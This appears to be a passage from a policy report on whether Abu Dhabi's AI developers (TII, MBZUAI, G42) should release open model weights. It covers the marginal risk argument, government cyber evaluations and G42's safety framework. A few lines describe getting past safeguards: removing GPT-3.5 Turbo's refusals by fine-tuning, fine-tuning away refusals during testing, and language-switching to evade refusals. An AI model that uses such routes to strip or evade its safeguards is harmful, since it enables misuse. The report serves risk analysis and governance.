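International standing is the best-documented motive. Perrigo (2024) reported in TIME that Falcon cost several million dollars to train, and that Al Bannai considered a boost to the UAE's reputation a sufficient return. Before the release, Al Bannai said, "we were not on the map". He made the decision to publish, so his account is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess. In TII's *Inside Falcon*, Hakim Hacid said that the model had changed how outsiders view the region. When K2 Think came out, Sheikh Tahnoon,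 G42's chairman, called it a step in advancing AI "from the UAE to the world", according to The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think* (2025).

Recruiting researchers is also a stated aim. Al Bannai expected the release to attract talent, according to a later TIME profile. Falcon's team had only 25 scientists, so even a few good hires would have mattered, but there is little evidence that openness brought them. MBZUAI credits IFM's offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris with drawing people from the leading AI centres, an explanation that has more to do with location than openness.

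TII also wants other countries to use its models. In Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, Hacid called open source a "strategic differentiator" and reported strong interest from governments, schools and businesses in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo signed agreements to use the UAE's models, according to TIME. In 2024, ATRC pledged $300 million to a Falcon Foundation to support the effort, according to TII's *The UAE’s big bet on openness is paying off*. Winning users is a stated aim, but the plausible suggestion that Abu Dhabi wants to turn those users into political influence comes from journalists, including Perrigo.

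The evidence on trust is more mixed. Ebtesam Almazrouei, then a director at TII, told The National (2023) that publishing Falcon's weights promoted transparency and accountability. MBZUAI and G42 promoted K2 Think by saying that researchers could study every step of how it learned to reason. That claim was overstated, because Alibaba had never published the training data for the underlying Qwen model. The developers do not seem to have said that they need openness to overcome suspicion of state-backed AI, but the inference is plausible, since a foreign ministry that runs Falcon on its own machines doesn't have to trust Abu Dhabi with its data.

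Independence from foreign providers is a stated aim, especially for K2. MBZUAI and its partners called K2 Think V2 a milestone for the UAE's "technological sovereignty". Al Bannai has said that countries need an open alternative to large companies' proprietary AI. Many governments share this concern. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, found that they mainly fear dependence on the United States and China. The US government's decision to block access to Anthropic's Fable model had strengthened that fear.

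The last reason, that a model behind the leaders costs little to give away, is a well-supported inference. The newsletter Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, while the use of open models is concentrated in a few of them. A model that trails both groups would earn little, and TII gave up its attempt to charge royalties within a week. ATRC also kept a commercial route open, launching a company called AI71 a few months before the foundation, according to Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* Even Al Bannai, the main advocate of open Falcon models, expected to keep the most valuable ones closed. He told TIME that hospitals and state-backed industries held private data, which he called "the real jewel", that could train future proprietary models for government and business clients.

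### How a dangerous capability changes the reasons

| Reason | Stated or inferred | Effect of crossing a dangerous capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| International standing | Stated | Stronger at launch, but reverses if someone traces an attack to the model |
| Recruiting researchers | Stated | Weaker, because papers and smaller open models also attract them |
| Adoption by other countries | Stated; political influence is inferred | Stronger for the recipients, but private transfers become more attractive |
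| Trust in a state-backed developer | Transparency is stated; the link to state backing is inferred | Reverses for governments worried about security |
| Independence from foreign providers | Stated | Stronger as a reason to build a model, and a reason to guard it |
| Low cost of giving a model away | Inferred | Disappears if the model leads the market, but survives if it trails |

Releasing a dangerous model could improve the UAE's standing at launch and damage it later. A model that led every other open release would bring the country more attention than K2 Horizon did, but blame for an attack might come a year later, when the developer could no longer withdraw the model. An official who thinks mainly about the launch would therefore see a stronger case for publishing as the danger increased. But Abu Dhabi could also get credit for a powerful model by letting outsiders test it without releasing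 the weights, since OpenAI and Anthropic have built their reputations largely on closed models.

Other countries would value a more powerful model more highly. The Stanford FSI memo suggests that even governments content with "good enough" AI may want the best models for a few purposes, and that the United States could offer them access in return for safety and security commitments. Abu Dhabi could make a similar bargain, but only while it controlled the weights. If it published them, Serbia or Uzbekistan could keep using the model without giving anything in return.

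Independence is a good reason for the UAE to train its own models, but not to publish their weights, which it already has. Publishing them makes other countries more independent. If the model were dangerously capable, publication would also give it to hostile states and criminal groups, which could use it to attack Emirati banks and power stations. Governments may overlook this risk for a while. Shared catastrophic risks have rarely been central to debates about AI sovereignty, according to Stanford FSI, though a serious attack on critical infrastructure could change that.

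Commercial interest will not necessarily keep a dangerous model's weights from being released. A dangerous capability threshold is an absolute level of ability, but a model's price depends on how it compares with its rivals. If the best closed models were half a year ahead of a new K2 model and several open ones matched it, the new model could give serious help with cyberattacks and still be worth very little to sell. MBZUAI would then lose little money by giving it away, while other people would bear the risk.

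The developers have said little about what they would do if their models became dangerously capable. Hacid told Rest of World that TII could update its terms or introduce further governance measures if safety concerns arose, but new terms would not remove copies people had already downloaded. He also said TII was building tools to observe how people use Falcon. Those tools could work on TII's own servers but not on private copies. When LLM360 (2024) released the first K2, it said it believed in a future in which "the community" creates artificial general intelligence, with "universal access for all innovators". Taken literally, that is a commitment to openness at any level of capability, but it is only one line on a model page, and MBZUAI could drop it at any time.

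### The marginal risk argument

None of these motives gives a developer much of an answer to someone who says that its next model could hurt people. The marginal risk argument does. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) helped to establish this way of thinking. Applied to a future K2, the argument goes like this:

1. An attacker will use the most capable model they can get.
2. Nobody can recall the open models that are already public, so attackers will always have at least the best of those.
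3. If the new K2 is no more capable than that model, it gives attackers nothing they lacked.
4. Withholding it would therefore prevent almost no harm, but would deprive honest users of a useful model.
5. MBZUAI should publish it.

In symbols, let R(c) be the risk when the best model an attacker can download has capability c. The risk added by a release is then:

added risk = R(max(new model, best existing open model)) − R(best existing open model)

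The new model adds no risk if it is weaker than the model it is compared with. If it is stronger, the added risk depends on how far ahead it is and whether it crosses an important capability threshold.

The argument currently works fairly well for K2 Horizon and hacking. K2 Horizon trailed other open models even at release, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has since ranked above even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). An attacker with enough hardware to run either model would have little reason to choose K2 Horizon.

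### How far open models trail closed ones

Besides how a release compares with other open models, it matters how dangerous those models already are. The best starting point is AISI's July 2026 estimate that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The seven-month figure comes from fewer tests, and AISI treats it as weaker evidence. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

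Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3 had moved ahead of other open models but remained well behind the best closed ones. One test asked models to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it for about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven.

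Moonshot's next model closed much of that distance. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that the new Kimi matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. These networks had stronger security than the earlier ones, so the result is more relevant to real targets, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while openly available models had become more capable. The new Kimi performed this well even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training data.

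| Estimate | Comparison | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro on short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks | About 4 to 5 months, from the release dates |

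Estimates of general ability vary more. The research group Epoch AI puts open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of overall capability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Some open models may have trained on the public questions or on close imitations. AISI's estimates are a better guide to hacking ability than either of these.

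These results support the marginal risk argument for cyberattacks, but for an uncomfortable reason. Existing open models are already so capable that a new Gulf model would add little. The results do not support publishing a model that could help with biological weapons. To make the argument about biology, a developer would first have to show that an equally helpful open model already existed.

### Where the argument fails

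One weakness is that small additions accumulate. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, each raising the risk by 5% over the best model already available. Each can fairly call its own addition small, but together they raise the risk by 63%. Such releases can come quickly. Özcan and colleagues point out that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable safety evaluations. They call for common standards because, as they note in their longer report, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's would show the total increase, but not how much harm MBZUAI could prevent by holding back alone. A sensible developer would therefore compare its model with both a fixed baseline and the best model already available.

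The formula also treats capability as a single number, though a model that is worse at programming could still be better at biology. It assumes that attackers can run whichever model is best, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it would take up about 1.5 terabytes, more than the memory of a server with eight H200 processors. The K2 Horizon flagship fits on that server at full precision, so a future K2 that only equalled Kimi would let many more people use the same capability.

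Comparing weights alone is even less adequate when a developer also publishes data, code and checkpoints, as IFM does, because these could help someone restore knowledge the developers had filtered out. If the best existing open model came with only its weights, a K2 with the same test scores would still give that person more to work with. IFM would need to assess the risk added by each item it planned to publish, and it could release the weights but hold back some checkpoints, or the reverse.

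The most serious problem arises if the Gulf model is the most capable open-weight model available. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. If Beijing tightened its draft controls, or if Moonshot and its rivals kept their next models closed, the existing open models would remain public, but the best open models would probably improve more slowly. At its recent pace, MBZUAI could pass them within a generation or two. It would then no longer be true that someone else had already published an equally capable model, and each K2 release would raise the level of capability available to attackers everywhere.

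That outcome is somewhat less likely than it looks, because a Chinese retreat would also slow IFM, which uses Chinese open models to generate training text. But IFM could still overtake a slower-moving baseline.

Even a brief lead over other open models would matter. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has the same abilities. If a K2 reached a dangerous level two months before the next open model, MBZUAI could give defenders two more months by delaying its release. That would help a hospital with a backlog of security updates a lot, but it would help much less against a biological weapon, because an effective defence could take years to develop.

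### The case for staying open

Open models help defenders as well as attackers. A small water company could use one to look for flaws in its own network without sending the details to a foreign provider, and no provider could later change or withdraw the model. It would also be cheap. One long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The low price helps criminals just as much, and the water company still has to repair the flaws it finds. Defensive use is therefore a good reason to make capable models cheap and widely available, but a weaker one for giving them to everybody at once, because a developer could give vetted defenders access some months earlier.

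Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues more broadly for openness in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, on the grounds that restrictions without a supervised alternative move risk around instead of reducing it. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the processors that AI needs, and the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters. Countries without such hardware cannot train their own leading models. If they also lose access to open weights, Gomes expects them to depend more on foreign services or turn to unmonitored providers and informal channels.

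The argument about unequal access is strong, but the evidence for displacement is less direct. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Because the smuggling case concerns hardware and the survey mostly concerns employees who ignore office rules, neither shows what people would do if developers stopped releasing the best open-weight models. It is still reasonable to expect some of them to look elsewhere.

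Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable. Researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20, using ten training examples, so a closed model is not necessarily safe. Still, OpenAI could block the technique for all its users at once, whereas MBZUAI could not block it in copies of K2 that people had already downloaded.

Gomes would put controls in the chips instead of restricting releases. New processors would keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing body, and would lose performance if they failed to do so. This might eventually make open models safer, but older chips would remain in use for years without these controls. One of the proposed rules would also let the most capable models run only on approved machines, to prevent unauthorised copying. Those models would no longer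 be open-weight in the usual sense, so even Gomes, who defends openness, seems to stop short of supporting free copying of the most capable models.

The benefits to poorer countries come mostly from smaller models. Gomes is thinking of versions that run on conventional servers, whereas K2 Horizon's flagship needs a machine that many universities could not afford. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reaches a similar position on safety grounds. It proposes three tiers of access and would keep weights closed only in the top tier, so that people could still adapt models in the other two to neglected languages and audit them independently. This is probably the best compromise available now, but it will be harder to maintain as small models improve, because a model that runs on a laptop may one day cross the same capability thresholds.

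Another argument for continuing comes from Hedlin, who writes that if the United States abandoned open weights, users would turn to Chinese models that may be more dangerous. The same argument would apply to Abu Dhabi if its models were safer than the alternatives, but in IFM's own tests, K2 Horizon gave usable help with malicious tasks more often than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. MBZUAI would have to improve its safeguards before it could rely on it.

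### Three scenarios

| Scenario | What the developers publish | Observable signs |
|---|---|---|
| Continued full release | Weights of every main model, with data and code for K2 | The next K2 flagship appears on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0 at launch; IFM keeps adding checkpoints and data; any tests on biological weapons appear after the weights |
| Open small models, closed flagship | Weights up to a certain size or level of ability | The flagship launches through an API only; the developer announces a limit for open release; new small models come from a larger one that nobody can download |
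| General closure | Papers and hosted services | Small models also launch without a download; IFM stops publishing checkpoints; existing model pages disappear or require approval |

MBZUAI will most likely continue full release with the next K2. It has built K2's reputation on openness, has little to sell, and can point to more capable Chinese models. A published test for biological and cyber capabilities before the launch would still be encouraging, because it would show that IFM had at least considered stopping.

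A closed flagship becomes more likely once one of the developers has a model worth selling. G42, which has the strongest commercial interest of the three, may be the first to have one. IFM could also switch to a closed flagship easily, because MBZUAI already offers K2 Horizon through an API run by partners such as Cerebras and Amazon's cloud service and would only need to withhold the weights. TII may already be moving towards a closed flagship. In 2024 Al Bannai told TIME that he was working on a larger model to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but TII has published only small models since.

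The developers would probably stop releasing weights altogether only after a shock, such as a major attack traced to a Gulf model or strong pressure from a foreign government. Without one, closing small models would lose them goodwill and improve safety very little. A few hosted-only launches would not show that a general closure had begun, because TII has launched specialised models that way while continuing to release the weights of others.

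If a developer keeps its flagship model closed, whether and when it later releases the weights may show why. A developer protecting its sales could release them once a better model had replaced the old flagship, but one worried about biological weapons would have to wait until defences improved or equally capable models were already public.

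## Who decides in Abu Dhabi

G42 has published a frontier safety framework that all but rules out releasing the weights of a model that crosses one of its thresholds. But MBZUAI builds the more capable models, and it did not sign the international commitments that led G42 to write the framework. The university's leaders and a few senior officials above them, some of whom also help run G42, would therefore decide whether to release a K2 model with dangerous capabilities.

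### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen organisations signed at first and four more joined later. G42 and TII were among the first sixteen, according to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a database entry. MBZUAI was not, and it is also missing from the later list of signatories in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.)

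Each signatory promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and to set thresholds for severe risk. The strictest promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), was not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if mitigations could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories also agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

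G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, a few days before the deadline, and presented it at the Paris summit that month. TII missed the deadline. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, and TII was not one of them. Seven other signatories had also failed to publish a framework.

The commitments are voluntary, and a signatory that breaks them risks little more than embarrassment. TII could also argue that they apply to frontier models and that a small model such as Falcon H1R is not one. That may excuse it from some of the testing, but it is a weaker excuse for having no framework, because writing one early settles the rules before anyone has a valuable model to release.

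MBZUAI's absence matters more because it has the most capable open-weight model of the three developers. Being a university would not have been much of an obstacle to signing, since TII is a research institute and signed. MBZUAI can still adopt the same rules voluntarily, but it currently has no commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

### What G42 counts as dangerous

G42's framework has one threshold for biology and one for cyberattack.

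| | Biological threats | Offensive cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model lets someone with only a beginner's knowledge of biology develop a weapon, or helps design new weapons that could do much more damage | The model automates powerful attacks, on secured or unsecured targets, that could cause critical damage |
| First tests | Public biology benchmarks such as LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio | Public hacking benchmarks such as Cybench and eyeballvul |
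| Deeper tests | Compare the model's answers about weapons development with experts' ability; possibly a safe laboratory trial in which some participants have the model's help and others do not | Have the model attack examples of secured targets in a safe environment |

Testers are supposed to bring out everything the model can do by fine-tuning it, giving it tools and overcoming its refusals. This suits open-weight models, since an attacker with the weights could do the same. METR also quotes a provision that G42 may test Arabic or Hindi models in those languages, which is sensible because a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in Arabic.

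G42's biological threshold is close to the one most other developers use. Its cyber threshold may be lower than OpenAI's, because G42 also counts attacks on unsecured targets. A model like Kimi K3, which can sometimes take over a simulated company network, might already reach the cyber threshold, depending on what G42 means by "powerful" and "critical damage". G42 has not put numbers on either term.

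*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) criticises this vagueness. The study, conducted for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. G42 names its benchmarks but does not state what score on any of them would cause concern. It scored 7% for setting a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it would accept. Other companies also did badly. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. SaferAI had a reason to mark G42 generously because it had helped write the company's framework, but it does not appear to have done so.

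Under the framework, if a G42 model does worse on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found "definitively below" the threshold, G42 also presumes that its own model is below it. This avoids expensive tests on weak models. The rule is stricter than the marginal risk argument, because the outside model must have been found below the threshold, not just be public already. But benchmark scores can mislead, because a model that does worse on general biology questions could still give more accurate information about one dangerous technique.

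G42 chose the two areas with advice from METR and SaferAI, based on how much harm each could cause and how feasible it would be to measure. It set no separate thresholds for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although one of its safeguards is meant to block advice on them. It may add thresholds for autonomous operation and manipulation later, but its announcement of the framework listed autonomous decision-making among the risks that the thresholds already assessed.

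### Why a model at the threshold would have to stay closed

G42 links its thresholds to four levels of safeguards. Each level has one standard for preventing misuse of a deployed model and another for protecting its weights.

| Level | Preventing misuse | Protecting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing new needed | Nothing new needed |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to get the weights |
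| 3 | Safeguards resist sophisticated attempts at misuse | Security resists state-backed attempts to steal the weights or key algorithmic secrets |
| 4 | Safeguards resist state-backed attempts at misuse | Security resists state-backed attempts to steal the weights |

G42 must have level 2 safeguards on both counts ready before a model reaches either threshold. The security standard requires it to be "highly unlikely" that a terrorist group will obtain the model. An open-weight release could not meet that standard, because anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face.

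The misuse standard would fail too. G42's online summary lists real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and the detection of unusual behaviour as level 2 safeguards, and these work only while G42 runs the model. G42 also wants to monitor models after deployment to check whether they have reached a threshold, which it could not do with copies that others run privately.

G42's most direct statement about open weights is in the same summary, which describes security level 1 as having "potential for open-source release" and does not use that phrase for any higher level. Together with the level 2 standard, this is strong evidence that G42 intended to publish only models below the thresholds.

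G42's level 2 objective concerns who could obtain the weights, however they do it. There is some room to argue that this doesn't cover open release, because G42 describes the security levels as protection against "theft", and giving weights away is not theft. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company accept a lower level of security if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The G42 rule that METR quotes has no such exception.

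G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the required level for preventing misuse, and must pause further development if it cannot reach the required level of security. The second rule makes sense for a model whose weights are poorly guarded but still private, but neither rule helps once the weights are public.

Level 3 would affect a developer that shares its methods, because its security standard protects "key algorithmic secrets" as well as weights. That would probably rule out publishing much of the code and many of the recipes that IFM releases with K2. The standard for level 4 mentions only the weights, so as written the top level seems slightly weaker than the one below it. G42 has not yet assigned level 3 to a particular threshold. It has promised to write a more advanced threshold once a model reaches one of the present ones.

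### Who can stop a release inside G42

G42's framework gave oversight of frontier models to a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board reviews risk assessments, investigates possible breaches of the framework and takes serious ones to the company's Executive Leadership Committee.

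One of the board's first four members had an obvious conflict of interest. When G42 (2025) announced the board, Andrew Jackson was both G42's chief responsible AI officer and the chief executive of Inception, the subsidiary that builds Jais, so he helped to oversee models that his own company wanted to release. The other three members were Alexander Trafton, Adele O'Herlihy and Martin Edelman, whose listed posts were in risk, responsible AI and law.

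By October 2025 G42 had a more elaborate system, which it described in G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025):

- A **review committee** assesses AI systems from every G42 company and can halt a project in extreme cases.
- A **frontier and sensitive-use committee** must approve frontier models before deployment.
- A **responsible AI team** signs off on projects and works with developers to reduce risks.
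- An **executive council** sets policy and reports to G42's board of directors.

If either committee finds the risk of a proposed project too high and the developers cannot reduce it, the project does not go ahead. So on paper, G42 staff could stop the release of a dangerous Jais model without asking anyone in government.

But their authority has limits. The executive council derives its power from G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. In October 2025 G42 described the council as "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had done little so far. A business leader can also ask in advance for an exception to the responsible AI policy, through the company's ordinary risk process. G42 does not say whether an exception could extend to the frontier thresholds.

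Senior managers can also change the framework. The governance board proposes amendments and the Executive Leadership Committee approves them, so managers who wanted to publish a powerful model could add an exception for open weights. They couldn't easily do this in secret, because outsiders have copies of the current text. But the delay and embarrassment of amending it might not deter them if the chairman wanted the release.

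Employees have one way to bypass their managers, an anonymous hotline that G42 runs through an outside company. Staff and business partners can use it to report concerns about AI. A report could alert compliance officers to a hidden test result, though those officers also work for G42.

### Audits and published results

G42 promised internal audits, an annual external review and a transparency report. It published the transparency report in October 2025, eight months after the framework, and described the external audits as still planned ("we will conduct annual external governance audits"). The first was not due until February 2026, so the audits were not overdue at that point. In May 2026, G42 still offered the framework on its website, and the download page showed no later version.

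The transparency report describes committees, training and risk forms at length but gives no results from tests for biological or cyber capabilities. It does not discuss any K2 model. It explains who is supposed to approve a frontier model but not whether any G42 model has come close to a threshold, which is what outsiders most need to know.

Along with the framework, G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models by their risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, built on a set of safety tests at its subsidiary Inception. Inception helped release Jais 2 ten months later, but the model's technical report included no such tests. Inception may have run them and kept the results private. If so, it could have published a short summary with very little effort.

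The transparency report also introduced "flow-down requirements", which can limit what outside users do with a model after it leaves G42. These could work in a contract with a hospital or a bank, but they do not fit an open release such as Jais 2, which came out two months later under Apache 2.0 with no such limits.

### Which releases the framework covers

G42 wrote its framework for "G42's" models and did not explain how it applies to a model launched with a partner. It is therefore unclear whether the framework covers the two K2 Think models, which MBZUAI built and the two organizations launched jointly after G42 had adopted the framework.

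| Release | G42's part | Does the framework apply? |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think (September 2025) | Launched it with MBZUAI | Arguably |
| Jais 2 (December 2025) | Its subsidiary Inception helped to build it | Yes |
| K2 Think V2 (January 2026) | Launched it with MBZUAI | Arguably |
| K2 Horizon (September 2026) | None named; the announcement credits IFM alone | Probably not |
| Jais 3 (October 2026) | Its subsidiary Inception42 helped to build it | Yes |

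The better reading is that G42 should have applied the framework to both K2 Think models. It put its name to them and took credit for them, and its Seoul promise covers deploying models as well as developing them. G42 could reply that it controlled neither the training nor the weights. That would be a fair reason for MBZUAI to run the tests, but G42 could still have refused to join the launch until it saw the results.

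For K2 Think, the framework would have required something like this:

1. Testers retrain a copy so that it stops refusing, then run it on the public biology and hacking benchmarks.
2. They compare its scores with those of an outside model that evaluators have already cleared.
3. If K2 Think scores lower, G42 presumes that it is below the thresholds and the release can go ahead.
4. If the benchmarks cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 runs the deeper tests.
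5. If the model has reached a threshold, its weights stay private.

OpenAI's gpt-oss was a good comparison for K2 Think. OpenAI had released it a month earlier after judging it to be below its own High capability thresholds, which are not identical to G42's but are similar for biology. If K2 Think scored below gpt-oss on the relevant tests, G42 could have cleared it in a few days. G42's framework would probably have allowed the release, and the only difference would have been a record of why.

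K2 Horizon would have been harder to clear. It trailed GLM 5.2 on several tests, but the shortcut applies only if someone has found GLM 5.2 to be definitively below the thresholds. AISI measured GLM 5.2's hacking ability but made no such finding. A developer following G42's rules would therefore probably have had to run the deeper tests on K2 Horizon, including the biological ones missing from IFM's published evaluation.

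G42's framework applies to Inception42's work on Jais 3, but a G42 review would have come too late, because MBZUAI had already published K2 Horizon, the model underlying Jais 3. The framework can protect the public from a K2-based model only if MBZUAI follows it before publishing the K2 model itself.

The simplest solution would be for MBZUAI to adopt G42's framework, or a stricter one, for its own models. The two already cooperate on safety, and they founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation with Microsoft. G42 describes the foundation, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, as independent of its founders. The foundation could review a K2 model before release, although blocking a founder's model would be awkward.

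### The officials above the developers

The people who oversee the three developers sit on a single council. In January 2024 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the president of the UAE, used his powers as Ruler of Abu Dhabi to create the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. He put it in charge of the emirate's policies and strategies for AI research, infrastructure and investment. His brother Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs the council.

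| Person | Position at a developer or its parent | Position on the council at its founding |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Chairman of G42 | Chairman |
| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42; trustee of MBZUAI | Member |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Chairman of MBZUAI's trustees | Member |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Secretary general of ATRC, which oversees TII | Member |

Al Mubarak also runs Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that has invested in G42. Peng Xiao helps lead both G42 and MBZUAI, so he is well placed to ask the university to follow G42's safety rules.

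TII has the shortest chain of command. Al Bannai decided to publish Falcon and could presumably stop the next release just as easily. TII has not announced a safety committee that he would need to consult, though it may have one.

Eric Xing, the president of MBZUAI, is both the person best placed to delay a K2 release and its main advocate. A board of trustees can normally tell a university president to wait, and MBZUAI's board has members with close ties to the government. But the trustees meet occasionally and deal with the whole university, so they would be unlikely to step in unless somebody brought them a worrying test result.

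At G42, Sheikh Tahnoon's board has authority over the chief executive and therefore over every safety committee in the company. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the board. He could object to the release of a dangerous Jais model, and G42 would find him hard to ignore because it depends on American technology. Microsoft has no board seat at MBZUAI, where the risk is larger.

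The council could set one rule for all three developers. Its responsibility for AI policy is broad enough for it to require them to test models before publishing the weights. It is less clear whether the council can formally forbid a particular release, but this probably matters little in practice. If Sheikh Tahnoon asked the other people listed in the table to hold a model back, it is hard to imagine any of them refusing.

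### Whether UAE law could block a release

G42's transparency report lists five national documents that guide its work: ethics guidelines from 2019, ethics principles from 2022, guidelines on AI and robotics from 2023, a charter from 2024 and the national AI strategy for 2031. These are statements of principle and plans. They set expectations for developers on safety and accountability, but such documents do not by themselves let an official forbid a company from releasing a model's weights.

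G42 also writes that oversight of AI "lies with the UAE Ministry of AI". The minister belongs to the federal government, whereas the council belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. The council would almost certainly have more influence in a dispute about a K2 release, because its members run the institutions involved.

Export control law is a more promising route. Federal Decree-Law No. 43 of 2021 regulates trade in goods, including software and technology, that could contribute to the spread of weapons. The Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation administers it. If a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, officials could argue that its weights are weapons-related technology and that sending them abroad requires a permit.

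It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed. Export controls usually cover listed items, such as certain fermenters or toxins, and a general-purpose language model does not obviously match any of them. They also require a known buyer in a known country, which an open release does not have. Beijing's registration rule has the same problem. The argument would be strongest for a specialised biology model and weakest for a general model like K2 that happened to contain dangerous biological knowledge.

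The government could act on TII and MBZUAI without a clear law, because it created both institutions and can give them instructions. A law would matter more for a release by a private company in the UAE that the ruling family does not control, or for a release that the government itself wants. In the second case, a licensing office or a court with independent powers might be the only domestic body able to object.

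### Stopping a release and ordering one

This concentration of authority could be an advantage in an emergency. Suppose IFM found two days before a launch that a new K2 could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Xing could call the chairman of the trustees, who could call Sheikh Tahnoon, and the release could be called off by that evening. They would not have to persuade shareholders or wait for a lawsuit. As national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon also has good reason to care about a weapon that could be used against the UAE.

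The same few people could also order a release. They might want the prestige of the world's best open model, or they might have promised one to a partner government. G42's committees could advise against it, but their authority comes from the chief executive. TII and MBZUAI have not shown that they have such committees. There is also little sign of a domestic regulator, court or opposition that could delay a launch the council wanted. The strongest outside pressure would probably come from the US government, which has obtained assurances from G42 in return for access to American chips.

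The public record supports the worry that these officials would release a dangerous model more than the hope that they would withhold it. Sheikh Tahnoon and Al Bannai have both publicly celebrated releases, and no official in the table is known to have withheld a model for safety reasons. This evidence is fairly weak, because none of the models released so far was clearly dangerous, and a decision to withhold one might never become public.

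Officials still seem unlikely to order the release of a model they know is dangerous. They would be taking a serious risk with their country's security and its supply of American chips, and they could get much of the prestige from a closed model. A dangerous model would more likely be released because nobody had tested it properly and so nobody thought to ask the officials. For example, an official who wanted to stop the release of K2 Horizon over biological risks would have had no published test to cite.

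The council could fix this without a new law or institution. It could require TII, MBZUAI and G42 to send it the results of biological and cyber tests a month before they publish any flagship model's weights, and to let an outside evaluator such as AISI repeat the tests. G42 has already written most of the necessary procedure. Outside evaluation would be the harder part, because the council would be giving a foreign body early access to the emirate's best model and the chance to embarrass the council in public.

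## American export controls on chips and model weights

The United States could try to prevent a release in Abu Dhabi by withholding advanced chips or by requiring a licence for the weights, but neither method would be reliable. Abu Dhabi can probably find enough chips to train another model the size of K2 Horizon, and no published condition on American chips in the UAE forbids releasing weights. American officials would have to impose a licence requirement before the weights were published, and they would need legal authority over a foreign developer's model.

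### How a chip licence works

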